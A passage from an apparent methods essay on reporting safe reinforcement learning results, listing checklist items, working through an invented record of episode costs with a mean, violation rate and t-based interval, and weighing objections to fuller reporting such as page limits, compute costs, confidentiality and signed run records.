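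8. **The number of runs and episodes, and which of them is the unit of analysis.** On the hardest driving level, counting episodes instead of runs made moderate evidence of an improvement look overwhelming.
9. **The method for calculating the interval.** In one sepsis study, three of four estimates from one method fell outside their own 95% intervals.
10. **Crashed or excluded runs, with reasons.** One racing run had saved only its untrained policy, and including it greatly raised the method's mean cost.
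11. **How much tuning each method received.** In a comparison of four methods on the *CRAX* block-pushing task, one training setting decided whether FOCOPS had the highest reward or the lowest.
12. **The exact version of the code, the libraries and the hardware.** The released code for ALGD contains an essential term that its paper does not mention.
13. **The cost of every test episode.** The average cost of three drone policies was within the limit, although one of them was clearly unsafe.

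### A completed record

In the invented example below, a team trains the robot among the hazard zones with a Lagrangian method and reports a mean episodic cost of 20.2 against a limit of 25. The last column shows whether a reader needs each item to recompute the mean cost from saved results, to rerun the training and tests, or to judge the claim.

| Item | Entry | Needed to |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe event | Cost of 1 for each step in a hazard zone, even if zones overlap | Rerun, judge |
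| Formula | Undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps, averaged over episodes and then over runs | Recompute, rerun, judge |
| Cost limit | 25 in training and tests. A mean of exactly 25 passes, and an episode is a violation only above 25 | Recompute, rerun, judge |
| Environment | Version 1.2, with a new random layout for each training episode and ten separate layouts for tests | Rerun, judge |
| Seeds | Training 0 to 5, tests 1000 to 1009. Repeated resets with the same seed gave identical layouts | Rerun |
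| Actions | Average action, no randomness, no safety filter | Rerun, judge |
| Checkpoint | Last one, after ten million steps | Rerun, judge |
| Runs and episodes | Five runs with ten episodes each. The run is the unit of analysis | Recompute, rerun, judge |
| Interval | 95%, two-sided, from the t-distribution over run means | Recompute, judge |
| Missing runs | Seed 5 stopped after four million steps because the disk was full. The team did not test it | Judge |
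| Tuning | 20 settings for this method and 20 for the baseline, with three separate runs of each | Judge |
| Code | Commit number, list of library versions, processor model and final settings | Rerun |
| Episode costs | All 50, listed below | Recompute, judge |

| Training seed | Cost of each test episode | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 0, 31, 18, 9, 22, 14, 27, 5, 16 | 15.4 |
| 1 | 20, 25, 8, 41, 17, 0, 29, 13, 24, 19 | 19.6 |
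| 2 | 6, 11, 0, 15, 23, 9, 4, 18, 12, 10 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 33, 52, 19, 47, 28, 61, 25, 38, 14, 44 | 36.1 |
| 4 | 17, 0, 26, 21, 35, 12, 8, 30, 19, 23 | 19.1 |

Anyone can now recompute the reported figure:

$$\frac{15.4+19.6+10.8+36.1+19.1}{5}=20.2$$

Fourteen of the 50 episodes had a cost above the limit of 25, so the violation rate is 28%. Two others had a cost of exactly 25, so the rate would be 32% if reaching the limit counted as a violation.

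The standard deviation of the five run means is 9.56. With five runs, a 95% interval from the t-distribution extends 2.776 standard errors on either side:

$$20.2\pm 2.776\times\frac{9.56}{\sqrt5}=20.2\pm 11.9$$

The interval goes from 8.3 to 32.1, which includes the limit of 25. The observed mean is below the limit, but the data do not establish that the training method meets it on average. If the team had treated the 50 episodes as independent, the interval would have been 16.3 to 24.1, entirely below the limit. A paper that gave only this narrower interval would appear to show that the method meets the limit, and readers could not find the mistake unless the paper also reported the episode costs or the unit of analysis.

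The record also shows that the policy from seed 3 has a mean cost of 36.1, so one of the five policies appears to be unsafe. The missing run could change the result too, because the average over all six runs would be within the limit only if that run had a mean cost of 49 or less. That seems likely given the other five, but the team could check by repeating the run.

The interval applies only to these ten test layouts. Readers also cannot calculate the discounted cost from these data, because that requires the cost of each step.

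### Objections to fuller reporting

The record above fits on about a page. Conference papers are short of space, but NeurIPS does not count its own checklist towards the page limit, and the episode costs can go in a separate file. Ten runs with 1,000 test episodes each produce 10,000 numbers, or about 50 kilobytes of plain text.

Computing cost is a more serious obstacle, because many teams cannot afford the number of runs that Jordan and colleagues consider necessary. But the record does not require a minimum number of runs, so a team with only five can report those, along with the wide interval that results. Readers can also recompute a figure from episode costs on an ordinary laptop, even if the original training took weeks on a cluster. For the largest systems, this may be the only check that most outsiders can afford. This could change, since other teams reproduced the Go program AlphaGo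 and the language model BERT within months of their release, as Pineau and colleagues point out.

Some authors cannot release everything. When NeurIPS drafted its code policy, researchers objected that health and financial data are private and that companies use proprietary software. Pineau and colleagues suggest that authors with private data also report results on a public benchmark. They also found that by the final deadline most industry authors said they had supplied code, though many had not done so at first.

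Confidentiality rarely justifies withholding the whole record. A company can keep its code and model weights private and still publish its definitions, tuning budget, excluded runs and episode costs. Others could then recompute the figure and judge the claim, although they could not rerun the training. For a language model, the equivalent of episode costs is the judge's label for every answer and human labels for a sample, which can be published without releasing any harmful instructions.

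Critics of code release also argue that it can spread mistakes. Pineau and colleagues agree that writing a new program from a paper's description has value, but argue that the original code makes both checking and rewriting much easier. The record also helps a second team find mistakes, because they can compare the code with a written definition.

Finally, authors may treat any list as a formality. This is easier when an entry is "Yes" and a reference to an appendix than when it is a number that has to agree with other numbers, as the impossible standard deviations in *SB-TRPO* show. Honest authors might notice such a conflict before publishing.

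Dishonest authors could still invent a consistent set of data. Keita and Homan present two plausible tables of results, both fabricated, and ask readers to pick the real one. They propose that conferences require signed records. In their system, K-Veritas, a program observes each training run without changing it, and an independent service signs a record of the code, settings, hardware activity and results. The record also counts failed and interrupted runs, which makes it harder to publish only the best ones. Authors could still do extra runs that the program doesn't observe.

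A signature also cannot show that a test measured the right thing. A signed record would have confirmed the costs in Tetteh and Fleming's driving tests, but it would not have shown that the tests used roads from training.
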